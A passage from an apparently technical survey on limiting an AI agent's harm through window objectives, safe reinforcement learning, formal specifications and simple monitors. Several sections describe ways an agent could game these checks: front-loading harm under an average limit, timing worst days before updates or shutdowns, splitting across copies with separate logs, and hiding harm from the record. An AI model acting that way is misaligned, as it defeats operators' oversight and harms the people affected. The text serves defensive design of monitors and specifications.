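An operator can still combine a direct window for the weaker limit with a prefix-independent one for the stricter limit by using the enlarged model that records each window's age and total. The operator first removes every action after which the agent could no longer guarantee that all windows close on time under the weaker limit. Every policy in the remaining model respects that limit from the first day. The operator can then apply the algorithm by Brihaye and colleagues to the remaining model to find the highest probability of eventually meeting the stricter limit.

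In the example with repeated attempts, this rules out even one attempt, because a failure would leave a window open for two days. The agent stays where it is forever, and its probability of meeting the stricter limit falls from almost 1 to 0.

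## Applying an average limit to a system that learns while it acts

All these checks need a model of the environment, or at least a list of the possible transitions. An agent that starts without one has to learn by acting, and some of what it tries will do harm that a better-informed agent would have avoided. It can still meet a limit on its average harm, but most proofs of this assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

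### Regret and violation

In constrained average-reward learning, the agent receives a reward r between 0 and 1 for useful work at each step, as well as the payoff w = c − h. It seeks the highest long-run average reward among policies whose long-run average payoff is at least 0. Let r* be the best average that a fully informed agent could achieve within this limit. After T steps,

regret = (r* − r₁) + … + (r* − r_T),

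violation = −(w₁ + … + w_T).

Regret measures the useful work lost, and violation measures the excess harm since the start. An operator needs to track both, because an agent can reduce its regret by doing more harm. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) compared their algorithm with four others over 32,000 steps. One older algorithm collected more reward than the best compliant policy would have, so its regret was negative, but its violation grew in proportion to time.

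The best guarantees keep both quantities to the order of √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this means:

| Steps T | Violation of order √T | Average violation per step | Violation of order T^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 464 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 10,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 215,443 |

The last column shows the rate that earlier practical algorithms achieved in the setting that Yu and colleagues study.

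To see where √T comes from, suppose two actions differ by 0.01 in the average harm they do. Random variation hides this difference for about 1/0.01² = 10,000 trials. An agent that chooses the worse action in all of these trials does 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 units of unnecessary harm, or √10,000. If the difference is larger, each mistake does more harm but the agent notices sooner. If it is smaller, 10,000 mistakes do less than 100 units of harm. Yu and colleagues cite results showing that √T is the best possible rate, up to logarithms, for an algorithm that controls regret and violation together.

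If violation stays within a fixed multiple of √T at every T, the agent meets the strict limit on average harm. Its total excess can still grow forever, as it does for the earlier agent that does its worst on square-numbered days and causes 1 unit of harm on every other day.

### Putting the violation into the state

A common way to enforce the limit during learning is to penalize harm. The agent maximizes its reward minus a weight times its violation, and the algorithm raises the weight when there is too much harm. But each new weight changes the objective, so the agent's earlier estimates of how good each state is no longer match it. Yu and colleagues avoid this by adding the violation so far, z, to the state. This is a budget counter like those described earlier, except that the agent can exceed the budget.

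If a step changes the violation from z to z′, the agent receives the reshaped reward

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′).

The penalty function Φ, which stays the same throughout learning, is 0 when z is negative. It rises slowly at first, then more steeply until z reaches √T, and then in a straight line with slope 2/γ. Here γ is a safety margin that the operator has to know, and some policy must achieve an average payoff of at least γ. With T = 10,000 and γ = 0.5, an extra unit of violation adds no penalty while z is negative, a penalty of about 2 units of reward when z is 50, and 4 units when z is 100 or more.

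Summing the reshaped rewards over the whole run cancels the intermediate penalties and leaves the total reward minus Φ(final violation). Yu and colleagues show that an ordinary learning algorithm, applied to the enlarged model, keeps regret plus this final penalty at most on the order of √T.

This is enough because the agent can gain only a limited extra reward through violations. A policy with margin γ can offset one unit of violation in about 1/γ steps, losing at most 1 unit of reward per step. A unit of violation therefore adds at most about 1/γ in extra reward. The penalty per unit eventually reaches twice that, which outweighs the gain from large violations. The final violation is therefore also of order √T, with a probability as close to 1 as the operator chooses.

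The operator has to know how much harm each action does in each state, but the algorithm can learn the transition probabilities. The algorithm also needs T in advance. If the agent has no planned end, the operator can restart the algorithm repeatedly, doubling T each time. The bounds then sum to about 2.4 times √T, but the permitted probability of failure has to shrink with each restart.

The bound's constants can make it uninformative for a long time. It contains the factor S²A, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With 100 states and five actions, this factor is 50,000. Yu and colleagues scale payoffs to lie between −1 and 1, so violation can never exceed T. Even if every other factor were 1, the bound would therefore restrict nothing until T passed 2.5 billion, which takes 79 years at one step a second. The algorithm is efficient in that it runs in polynomial time,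 but that time grows as S²A × T^(5/2), or about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations for a million steps in this model.

### Why a signed total can hide early harm

Violation in this sense is a signed total, so later compliance cancels earlier harm. If the agent starts with 1,000 worst days and does no harm afterwards, an evaluation with T = 10,000 records no violation.

The reshaped reward has the same weakness. Because the intermediate penalties cancel, an agent that later offsets its early harm ends up with no net penalty for it. The agent can also build up slack in advance, since violations are not penalized while z is negative. Some papers report "zero violation" in this signed sense. Yu and colleagues note that in one of them this means the expected total is at most 0 after enough steps, "not safety at every step".

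An operator can partly address this problem by also logging the highest excess so far. For the agent with the long bad start, that figure stays at 9,000 however well the agent behaves later. But the guarantee bounds only the violation at step T, not the peak.

### The assumption that mistakes can be undone

Yu and colleagues, like most researchers in this area, assume weak communication, which means that the states fall into two groups. The agent can get from any state in the first group to any other in that group by some policy, and it eventually leaves every state in the second group for good, whichever memoryless policy it follows. The agent can therefore always return to any state in the first group.

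The example with breakable equipment violates this assumption. A careful agent can keep the equipment intact forever, but it can't restore the equipment once it breaks. Weak communication therefore rules out permanent damage that the agent could have avoided. It allows damage that happens under every policy, such as wear that eventually destroys the equipment.

Even very slow repair satisfies the assumption, but it weakens the guarantee. If broken equipment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of repair each day, a careful agent that starts with broken equipment spends about 1,000 days receiving a payoff of −1 instead of +1, a loss of about 2,000 units. Dividing by W = 9 to fit the scale that Yu and colleagues use gives a loss of about 222. Their bound on violation contains the square of this number, about 49,000.

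The assumption also applies only to the states in the operator's model. A hospital's model that returns to "normal operation" after each accident may be weakly communicating even though an injured patient never recovers.

### When the first action decides everything

Wang and Si give an example of what can go wrong without weak communication. From the starting state, one action leads to a final state where the agent earns 1 per step forever, and the other leads to a final state where it earns nothing forever. The two candidate models differ only in which action leads where, so the best long-run average is 1 in both.

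Suppose the agent takes the first action with probability q. If that action is the right one, its expected regret after T steps is

T − (T − 1)q,

so its regret per step tends to 1 − q. In the other model, it tends to q. At least one of these numbers is 1/2 or more, so every policy has regret that grows in proportion to T in at least one of the models. The best compromise is to toss a coin, which gives an expected regret of 5,000.5 after 10,000 steps in either model. The agent finds out which model is true on its second step, but by then it can't use the information.

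The same example applies to harm. Suppose the good final state causes no harm, the bad one causes 2 units a day, and the limit c is 1. An agent that tosses a coin has an expected average harm of 1 in both models, so it meets the limit in expectation. But on half of its runs, it exceeds the limit by 1 unit every day forever. A better learning algorithm can't help, because the agent has no data when it makes the only decision that matters.

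### Following the worst case and testing it

With weak communication, the agent has time to learn, and Wang and Si prove that it can achieve the best average possible in the worst candidate model. An ordinary learning algorithm can do this, but it has to keep experimenting, so its shortfall typically grows like √T. Wang and Si also construct a policy whose expected shortfall stays bounded.

The policy divides time into stages of 2, 4, 8, 16 steps and so on. At the start of each stage, the agent assumes that the worst-case model is true and follows an optimal policy for it. Meanwhile, it runs a statistical test of how well the observed transitions fit that model. If the fit is too poor, the agent switches to an ordinary learning algorithm for the rest of the stage.

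The test divides the probability that a broad mixture of alternative models assigns to the observed transitions by the probability that the worst-case model assigns to them. It rejects the worst-case model if this ratio reaches 1/ρ or if a transition occurs that the worst-case model rules out. When the worst-case model is true, the expected value of the ratio never exceeds 1, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/ρ is at most ρ. When that model is false in a way the agent can observe, the expected time until rejection grows only with the logarithm of 1/ρ.

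A cautious test is therefore cheap, and the agent can make false alarms rapidly less likely. Wang and Si set ρ to 2^(−ζj) in stage j, where the operator chooses ζ above 1. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, a false alarm costs at most the length of the stage. With ζ = 2, the figures are:

| Stage | Length in steps | Probability of a false alarm, at most | Expected loss, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
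| 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 32 | 1/1,024 | 1/32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1/1,048,576 | 1/1,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 1 in 1.1 trillion | about 1 in a million |

The expected losses over all stages add up to at most 1. Wang and Si's full bound on the expected shortfall is

2^ζ/(2^ζ − 1) × D + 1/(2^(ζ−1) − 1),

where D is the difference in bias between the best and worst starting states under the worst-case policy. With D = 6 and ζ = 2, the bound is 9, however long the agent runs.

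If a different model is true, the agent loses some time in each stage before the test rejects, but afterwards it can earn more than the worst-case average. Its surplus over that average eventually grows without bound. It may first fall behind that average by an amount that depends on the true model, and the formula above doesn't cover this early loss.

The result assumes that every candidate model is weakly communicating, that one of them governs the whole run, and that there is a single worst-case model. It also assumes that either the worst-case policy keeps visiting every state under that model, or every other candidate produces different transitions among the states that the policy keeps visiting. Without this last assumption, the test might never detect that the worst-case model is false.

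Wang and Si also have no separate limit on harm, so to apply their result, an operator must make the agent's objective the payoff c − h, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The bound on the shortfall then also limits expected excess harm, if the agent can keep average harm to c even in the worst-case model. Harm in a particular run can still be much higher than expected.

### Safe policies throughout training

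Some methods require that the agent try only safe policies. Researchers call such a method "anytime" if the operator can stop training at any point and still have a safe policy.

*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) presents an algorithm for an agent that learns in episodes of fixed length. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm estimates the policy's expected reward and cost, and how both would change if it adjusted the policy. It then takes a step that improves the reward, but shortens or redirects the step if the expected cost might exceed its limit. If the current policy is safe or nearly safe, and the batch is large enough, the next policy is safe with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

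This probability applies to each update, so the operator has to account for the risk of failure at every update. Setting δ to 1/300,000 is enough to be 99% sure that 1,500 updates all produce safe policies. Because the required number of episodes depends on the logarithm of 1/δ, each update then needs at most about 2.4 times as many episodes as it would for 99% confidence in a single update.

Mestres and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. About 99.96% of the policies during training met the estimated limit on harm. With a method that penalizes harm instead, the share was 27% or 85%, depending on the initial penalty.

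However, "safe" here means that the expected discounted cost of an episode stays within a limit, so the robot may still hit an obstacle in some episodes. In a follow-up, *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) explain how an operator can choose the cost to limit the probability of any unsafe step. With 50 steps and a discount factor of 0.98, every step has a weight of at least 0.36. If the expected discounted number of unsafe steps is at most 0.0036, the probability of at least one unsafe step in an episode is therefore at most 1%. Over 1,000 episodes, this still allows about ten with an unsafe step.

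*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that limits the expected total cost of every policy the agent deploys. The algorithm draws many possible versions of the environment's dynamics and accepts a policy only if the policy meets a slightly stricter limit in all of them. With enough versions, at least one is very likely to be close to the true dynamics. Every policy deployed across all episodes then meets the original limit with high probability, so the operator doesn't have to add up a separate chance of failure for each update.

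If the limit for an episode equals the harm allowed for its length, the expected excess harm is at most 0 at the end of every episode, including the first. This is a much stronger guarantee than a limit on the long-run average. But an allowance of 10 units per episode would still permit 1,000 units in one episode out of 100.

The agent also needs some prior knowledge. Vignola and colleagues assume an initial model with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy that is safe under every version of the dynamics within that bound. In a test with a remote-controlled race car, they obtained this knowledge from recorded drives. The car then improved on its initial policy while staying within its cost limit.

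Both groups assume that each episode starts afresh. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively requires manual resets, which are difficult in practice. The resets serve much the same purpose as weak communication, because someone has to repair the equipment before the next episode begins. Extending the method to an agent that runs without resets remains future work.

### Limits on every run and every step

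For some harms, even a low expected amount is too much. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) aim for policies that, with probability 1, do no harm at any step. Because harm can't be negative, this is the same as requiring the expected total harm to be 0.

Their method requires each update to achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available nearby, and uses the remaining freedom to improve the reward. They don't require the full reduction because that could keep the agent from learning useful behavior. Suppose an agent can do useful work in a second room but sometimes takes a dangerous action there. The fastest way to reduce harm may be to stop entering the room, and the agent might then never learn to work there safely.

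In a finite model where a harmless policy exists, an idealized version of the method brings the expected cost to 0 in the limit, but it doesn't guarantee a cost of 0 after any particular number of updates. A cost that halves with each update, for example, approaches 0 but never reaches it. The method therefore doesn't guarantee that the system meets the requirement while it is learning, even though the requirement applies to every step. Wagner and colleagues also assume that training takes place in simulation or another controlled setting where accidents do no real damage.

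Other researchers limit the running total of harm on every run. Yu and colleagues describe Sauté RL, which records in the state how much more harm is allowed and aims to impose an infinite penalty for exceeding that amount. They also describe work by Jeremy McMahan and Xiaojin Zhu on "anytime constraints", which the running total must satisfy at every step with probability 1. "Anytime" here means at any moment within a run, whereas Mestres and colleagues use it for moments during training.

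| Approach | What it bounds | When the bound holds | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | signed excess harm on a run | at step T, with high probability | weak communication and a known margin |
| Wang and Si | expected shortfall | in the long run | weak communication and one worst-case model |
| Mestres and colleagues | expected discounted cost of an episode | for each new policy, with high probability | a safe or nearly safe current policy |
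| Vignola and colleagues | expected total cost of an episode | for all deployed policies, with high probability | an initial model that certifies a safe policy |
| Wagner and colleagues | harm at any step | only in the limit of training | a setting where accidents do no real damage |
| Anytime constraints | running total at every step | with probability 1 | a budget that no possible outcome exhausts |

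If a limit must hold on every run during learning, the agent can try an action only if every outcome the operator can't rule out is acceptable. If the operator knows which transitions are possible, the earlier algorithms for hostile environments can identify the unacceptable actions. The operator can remove these before learning begins and let the agent learn the probabilities by using the others. In Wang and Si's example with two actions, this test would remove both, since either might lead to the bad state. The operator would then have to find out which action is right before letting the agent act.

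## Writing the limit into an AI system's safety specification

Once an operator has chosen a limit and checked that some policy can meet it, the operator still has to write it down precisely enough for a person or a program to check. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a general framework for such checks. It has three parts:

- A world model describes how the agent's actions affect the world. For each state and action it gives one or more probability distributions over what happens next, with several where the designers can't settle on one.
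- A safety specification assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each combination of a policy and a world model. It could be the probability that the agent never injures anyone permanently.
- A verifier calculates this number or proves a bound on it. The system passes if the result lies in a range that the operator has declared acceptable.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this kind of work as a priority. ARIA, a British research agency, funds a programme based on such work, called Safeguarded AI. In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that the programme would stop developing specialised AI systems for the task, because general models were improving so quickly, and would build a broader set of verification tools instead. According to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, a timely international agreement to run powerful AI only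 behind such checks had become less likely by May 2026.

Proofs are becoming much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the AI model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. As proofs become routine, Ammann expects that people will have to place most of their trust in the specifications and assumptions behind them. A mistake in a specification then does more damage, because a correct proof makes the system look safe.

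### A correct certificate for a harmful policy

In formal verification, a property is a safety property if every run that violates it does so at a definite moment. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more broadly, so their framework also allows a specification such as "the probability that the long-run average harm is at most 1".

The agent with the long bad start does 10,000 units of harm over 1,000 worst days and none afterwards. A verifier can still correctly certify that it meets the limit with probability 1. This can happen even if the world model is perfect and the proof is short enough for anyone to read.

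An agent that optimises something else within the limit may even have a reason to do this harm. Suppose a hasty day produces 2 units of useful work and a careful day produces 1, and the agent maximises its discounted total of work. Being hasty for N days and careful ever after meets the average limit for every N, so the agent can always increase its total by putting off careful conduct for another day. With a discount factor of 0.999, being hasty for only the first 10,000 days achieves over 99.99% of the total from being hasty forever.

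Dalrymple and colleagues want agents to be able to satisfy a specification completely, so that they have no reason to keep optimising for it. This makes sense for a limit on harm, but an agent can satisfy a limit on average harm entirely through its conduct in the distant future.

Errors in the world model further weaken a guarantee about the distant future. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a guarantee proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1/10,000 and one step per day, this bound is 99.7% for 30 days and 37% for 10,000 days. It tends to 0 as n grows, so it gives no assurance about a long-run average.

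### What a log can settle

Every real deployment ends, so an operator who limits only the long-run average will never be able to prove a breach from the log.

*Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023) separates the part of a numerical objective that a monitor can track, which is the best value the run can still achieve, from the part that it can't. If the agent can always stop doing harm, its best achievable average payoff is +1 after every log, even one with a century of worst days, so a monitor for the average would always show +1.

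| Requirement | Can a log prove a violation? | Can a log prove compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | no | no |
| Fixed or bounded window | no | no |
| Direct window of 30 days, no end date | yes | no |
| Direct window of 30 days, deployment of 10,000 days | yes | yes, at the end |

The operator could also inspect the agent's code, but this doesn't always help. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. Certifying that program as safe means proving Goldbach's conjecture. More generally, Pérez-Acle proves that finite evidence can confirm every case of a rule about visible behaviour only if a finite record of events settles each case. No finite record can settle whether a program meets or breaks a limit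 on its long-run average, so no checkable list can be complete for the programs that meet the limit, or for those that break it. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a related limitation for any sound verification system whose proofs a computer can list.

These results concern arbitrary programs. The earlier algorithms for windows avoid the problem because they work on models with finitely many states. An operator can also refuse any program that comes without a proof, though this excludes some safe programs. A time limit makes every rule decidable, but Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that is always right must take almost as long on some programs as running them for the whole period.

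### Choosing the clauses

The operator should first ban harms that nobody can undo, such as deaths and permanent injuries, since later harmless days can't make up for them. If no policy can guarantee that these harms never happen, the operator can instead set a very low maximum probability that any of them occurs during the whole deployment.

The operator then has to define the harm h that remains. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an event causes harm if its outcome is worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better outcome. The operator has to write down the default, because it can determine whether an event counts as harm. If the default for a delivery system is last year's delays, an agent that keeps everyone waiting just as long does no harm under this definition.

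When the operator records harm also matters. Under an average limit, the operator has to count a lasting injury every day, but with a direct window the operator should record the whole harm on the day of the event. If the operator spread the harm out instead, four 10-unit accidents on consecutive days could appear as 1 unit a day for 40 days, and every window would close immediately.

The specification should then state the limit c, the window length ℓ and the most harm possible in one day. With c = 1, ℓ = 30 and at most 10 units a day, the earlier formula gives a permitted excess of 27 units, the excess from three worst days in a row. If the operator can accept only 18, the window has to be 20 days. Because readers may not know the term "direct", the specification should also say that every window must close on time, starting with the one that opens on day 1. If even harm within the limit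 would add up to too much, the operator also needs a cap on total harm.

The specification should say whether a negative payoff means too much harm or too little. If it mentions a long-run average, it should also say that the bound applies to the limit superior of average harm. The operator has to fix the day the count starts and rule out restarts.

Before adopting the result, the operator should run the earlier checks to find out whether one policy can meet all the clauses. Software that handles only long-run averages can do this. Bordais and colleagues enlarge the model so that its state records the worst window so far, which makes the expected long-run average in the enlarged model equal to the expected value of the direct window objective in the original.

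### A complete specification for the daily-harm agent

With these choices, the specification could read as follows:

1. **Banned harms.** On no possible run does the agent cause a death, a permanent injury or permanent damage to the equipment. Nothing offsets a breach.
2. **Measured harm.** hₜ is all other harm that the agent causes on day t, on the operator's scale from 0 to 10. The operator records the full harm of an event on the day it happens. hₜ is never negative, and benefits don't reduce it.
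3. **Sign.** The payoff is wₜ = 1 − hₜ. A negative payoff means harm above the limit.
4. **Clock.** Day 1 is the first day on which the agent can affect anything outside a test environment, including during set-up. The count continues through updates, retraining, shutdowns, redeployment and replacement by a successor. All copies share one record.
5. **Direct window.** For every day i ≥ 1, there is a k between 1 and 30 such that wᵢ + wᵢ₊₁ + … + wᵢ₊ₖ₋₁ ≥ 0.
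6. **Total cap.** h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ ≤ 1,000 for every day n ≥ 1.
7. **Assurance.** Clauses 1, 5 and 6 hold on every run that the world model allows, not just with high probability.
8. **Long-run average.** The upper limit of the average harm per day is at most 1. This follows from clause 5 and doesn't replace it.
9. **Response.** If the monitor raises an alarm, a backup system takes over, and the alarm stays on the record. The backup also takes over when the total harm reaches 950 units, which leaves 50 for any harm that the handover causes.
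10. **End.** The operator doesn't schedule a shutdown for a day on which a window is still open.

Clause 5 limits any n consecutive days to n + 27 units, so the agent can't use up the cap before day 973. Without the last clause, the agent could have three worst days just before a planned shutdown and never have to make up for them.

The backup system comes from Dalrymple and colleagues, who point out that simply switching off an AI system can be dangerous. A self-driving car, for example, still needs a controller that can bring it to a safe stop.

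### A monitor with one total and one counter

A program can monitor the direct window with two numbers, a running total T and a counter k, which both start at 0. Each evening it does the following:

1. Add 1 to k, and add c − h to T.
2. If T is 0 or more, the window has closed. Set T and k back to 0.
3. Otherwise, if T + (ℓ − k) × R is below 0, raise the alarm.

As before, R is the most that the agent can make up for in a day. The expression in the third step is therefore the highest total that the agent can still reach before the deadline. With c = 1, R = 1 and ℓ = 30, four worst days in a row look like this:

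| Day | Harm | Total T | Days left | Highest total still possible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −9 | 29 | 20 | continue |
| 2 | 10 | −18 | 28 | 10 | continue |
| 3 | 10 | −27 | 27 | 0 | continue |
| 4 | 10 | −36 | 26 | −10 | alarm |

The fourth worst day sets off the alarm 26 days before the deadline.

The monitor needs to follow only the oldest open window, because of the inductive property that Chatterjee and colleagues describe. This is also enough for the early alarm. While the oldest window is open, its total has been negative every day, so any window that opened later has a smaller loss and a later deadline. If the agent can still close the oldest window in time, it can close the others in time too.

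If harm comes in whole units, at most 435 combinations of T and k can occur in an open window before an alarm. A verifier can add these combinations to the states of its world model, along with one value for "closed" and one for "alarm", and then check that the agent never reaches "alarm". This requires 437 copies of each state, far fewer than the 8,401 in the earlier construction, because the monitor discards hopeless windows at once. The total cap also requires a sum of all harm that never resets.

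The alarm sounds only after the harm has happened. To prevent the violation, the operator can run the third step before each action, using the most harm the action could do. After three worst days, this check would allow only harmless actions until the window closes.

R must be realistic. If the agent can't avoid doing 0.2 units of harm a day, R is 0.8. Three worst days then leave a best possible total of −27 + 27 × 0.8 = −5.4, so the alarm sounds on the third day. With R = 1, the total would be 0 and the alarm wouldn't sound that day. When the possible recovery depends on the state, the operator can replace (ℓ − k) × R with the highest total the agent can guarantee from its current state, which the earlier algorithm for hostile environments calculates.

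### How a specification fails and how to notice

The most likely mistake is a clause that applies only eventually. This may be explicit in the wording ("in the long run", "from some point on") or hidden. Brihaye and colleagues introduce windows to get acceptable behaviour "all along their infinite execution", but the standard versions allow any finite number of late windows. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes rejecting an action if a cautious but plausible theory predicts too high a probability of harm. The paper proves that, when observations are independent, this prediction is never lower than the true probability after some number N of observations. The theorem gives no value for N, so the agent's first actions have no such protection.

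An operator can find these mistakes by applying the written specification to histories with known verdicts. Each history below exposes a different error:

| Test history | Correct result | Error if the specification accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 worst days, then no harm | alarm on day 4 | the limit applies only eventually |
| 10 units on square-numbered days, otherwise 1 | alarm on day 9 | an average has replaced the window |
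| Doubling blocks of 3 units a day and none | alarm on day 26 | the average uses the wrong limit |
| 100 harmless days, then 11 worst days | alarm on day 104 | the agent can save up |
| 3 worst days and 27 harmless ones, repeated | total cap broken on day 992 | the total cap is missing |

This is especially important if a language model translated the operator's wishes into formal clauses. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of such translations into a planning language had the right meaning.

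Clock resets are harder to spot, because each part of the log looks fine by itself. Suppose the monitor starts again from 0 at every update. The agent can do 1 unit of harm a day and then have three worst days just before each update. With resets every n days, where n is at least 3, it can average 1 + 27/n units a day forever without an alarm:

| Days between resets | Harm per day without an alarm |
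|---|---|
| 3 | 10 |
| 7 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 1.9 |
| 365 | 1.07 |

An agent that gets an update every three days could cause the maximum harm every day if each update started a new record. Similarly, ten copies with separate records could together cause an excess of 270 units in three days. An auditor can detect both by combining the logs and looking for any stretch of n days with more than n + 27 units of harm.

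Some good safety practices make resets more likely. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time and verifying it again before each renewal, which makes each proof easier. The US standards agency NIST (2026) supports a security model in which operators continuously monitor and update AI systems. Both practices are compatible with a direct window if T and k carry over and the verifier starts each new proof from their current values. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) found a related problem with programs that override unfair decisions. One method builds these programs for a fixed period, but it doesn't guarantee fairness when the periods repeat.

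Harm can also move to something the operator doesn't measure. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so once an AI system optimises for it. Bengio and colleagues describe a more direct route, in which the agent creates an unusual situation where harm occurs but the record shows none. An operator can notice the problem only with a second source the agent doesn't influence, such as hospital records or complaints. If recorded harm falls while complaints stay the same or rise, the operator should suspect the measurements before crediting the agent.

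Finally, a single score may let the agent offset one kind of harm with another. If the score adds up delays and injuries, the agent can eliminate delays and cause more injuries without changing the total. The operator can see this by plotting each kind separately. Counting benefits as negative harm is even worse. After 11 worst days the total is −99, but one day with a recorded benefit of 100 units would add 101 and close the window. The monitor wouldn't raise an early alarm either, because R would have to be 101. Using a separate window for each kind of harm prevents such trades. Proving that a policy can satisfy all of the windows is very hard, as we saw, but monitoring them needs only one total and one counter for each kind.

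### Window objectives and today's AI agents

No published work seems to apply window objectives to agents built on large language models. The recent work is theoretical. Gaba and *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes* (2025) both study MDPs with known probabilities, using the fixed and bounded versions of the objective, which do not depend on how a run starts.

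Research on language-model agents has mostly taken a different direction. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in such agents. They define a plan as a finite sequence of actions, which removes the infinite future but not the problem with averages. A 10,000-day plan with a limit of 1 on average harm can still begin with 1,000 days of maximum harm. They found that run-time monitoring was the most mature enforcement method, but its guarantees covered only single steps or short periods. In one study, monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. They rated the evidence for most of their main findings as very weak.

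The closest existing work is probably by Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*. They built a guardrail that predicts whether a language-model agent is heading for a failure and replaces its action with a safer one if necessary. In one example, a shopping assistant has to keep its user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. The margin is the balance minus that cost, and the value of a situation is

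the maximum, over all policies, of the lowest margin at any time from now on.

If this value is negative, no policy can avoid a failure. The objective resembles a credit limit more than an average, because a low balance on the first day counts as much as one ten years later, and later savings can't make up for it. In simulations of driving, online shopping and driver assistance, the guardrail was more reliable than guardrails that classify text and block it. However, Pandya and colleagues train it by trial and error on an approximate version of this formula, so it comes without a proof.

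The same method could in principle enforce a direct window. The designer would give T and k to the guardrail as inputs and use the highest total still possible as the margin. This margin turns negative exactly when the monitor would raise its alarm. It is not yet known whether a language-model agent could learn to respect such a margin over weeks or months.

Proving compliance in advance is further off, because nobody has a finite model of everything such an agent might encounter. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models in a form a verifier can analyse, but this is still a research programme. The monitor doesn't need a world model if R is known. An operator could use it with an existing agent, provided someone can measure the agent's harm each day.
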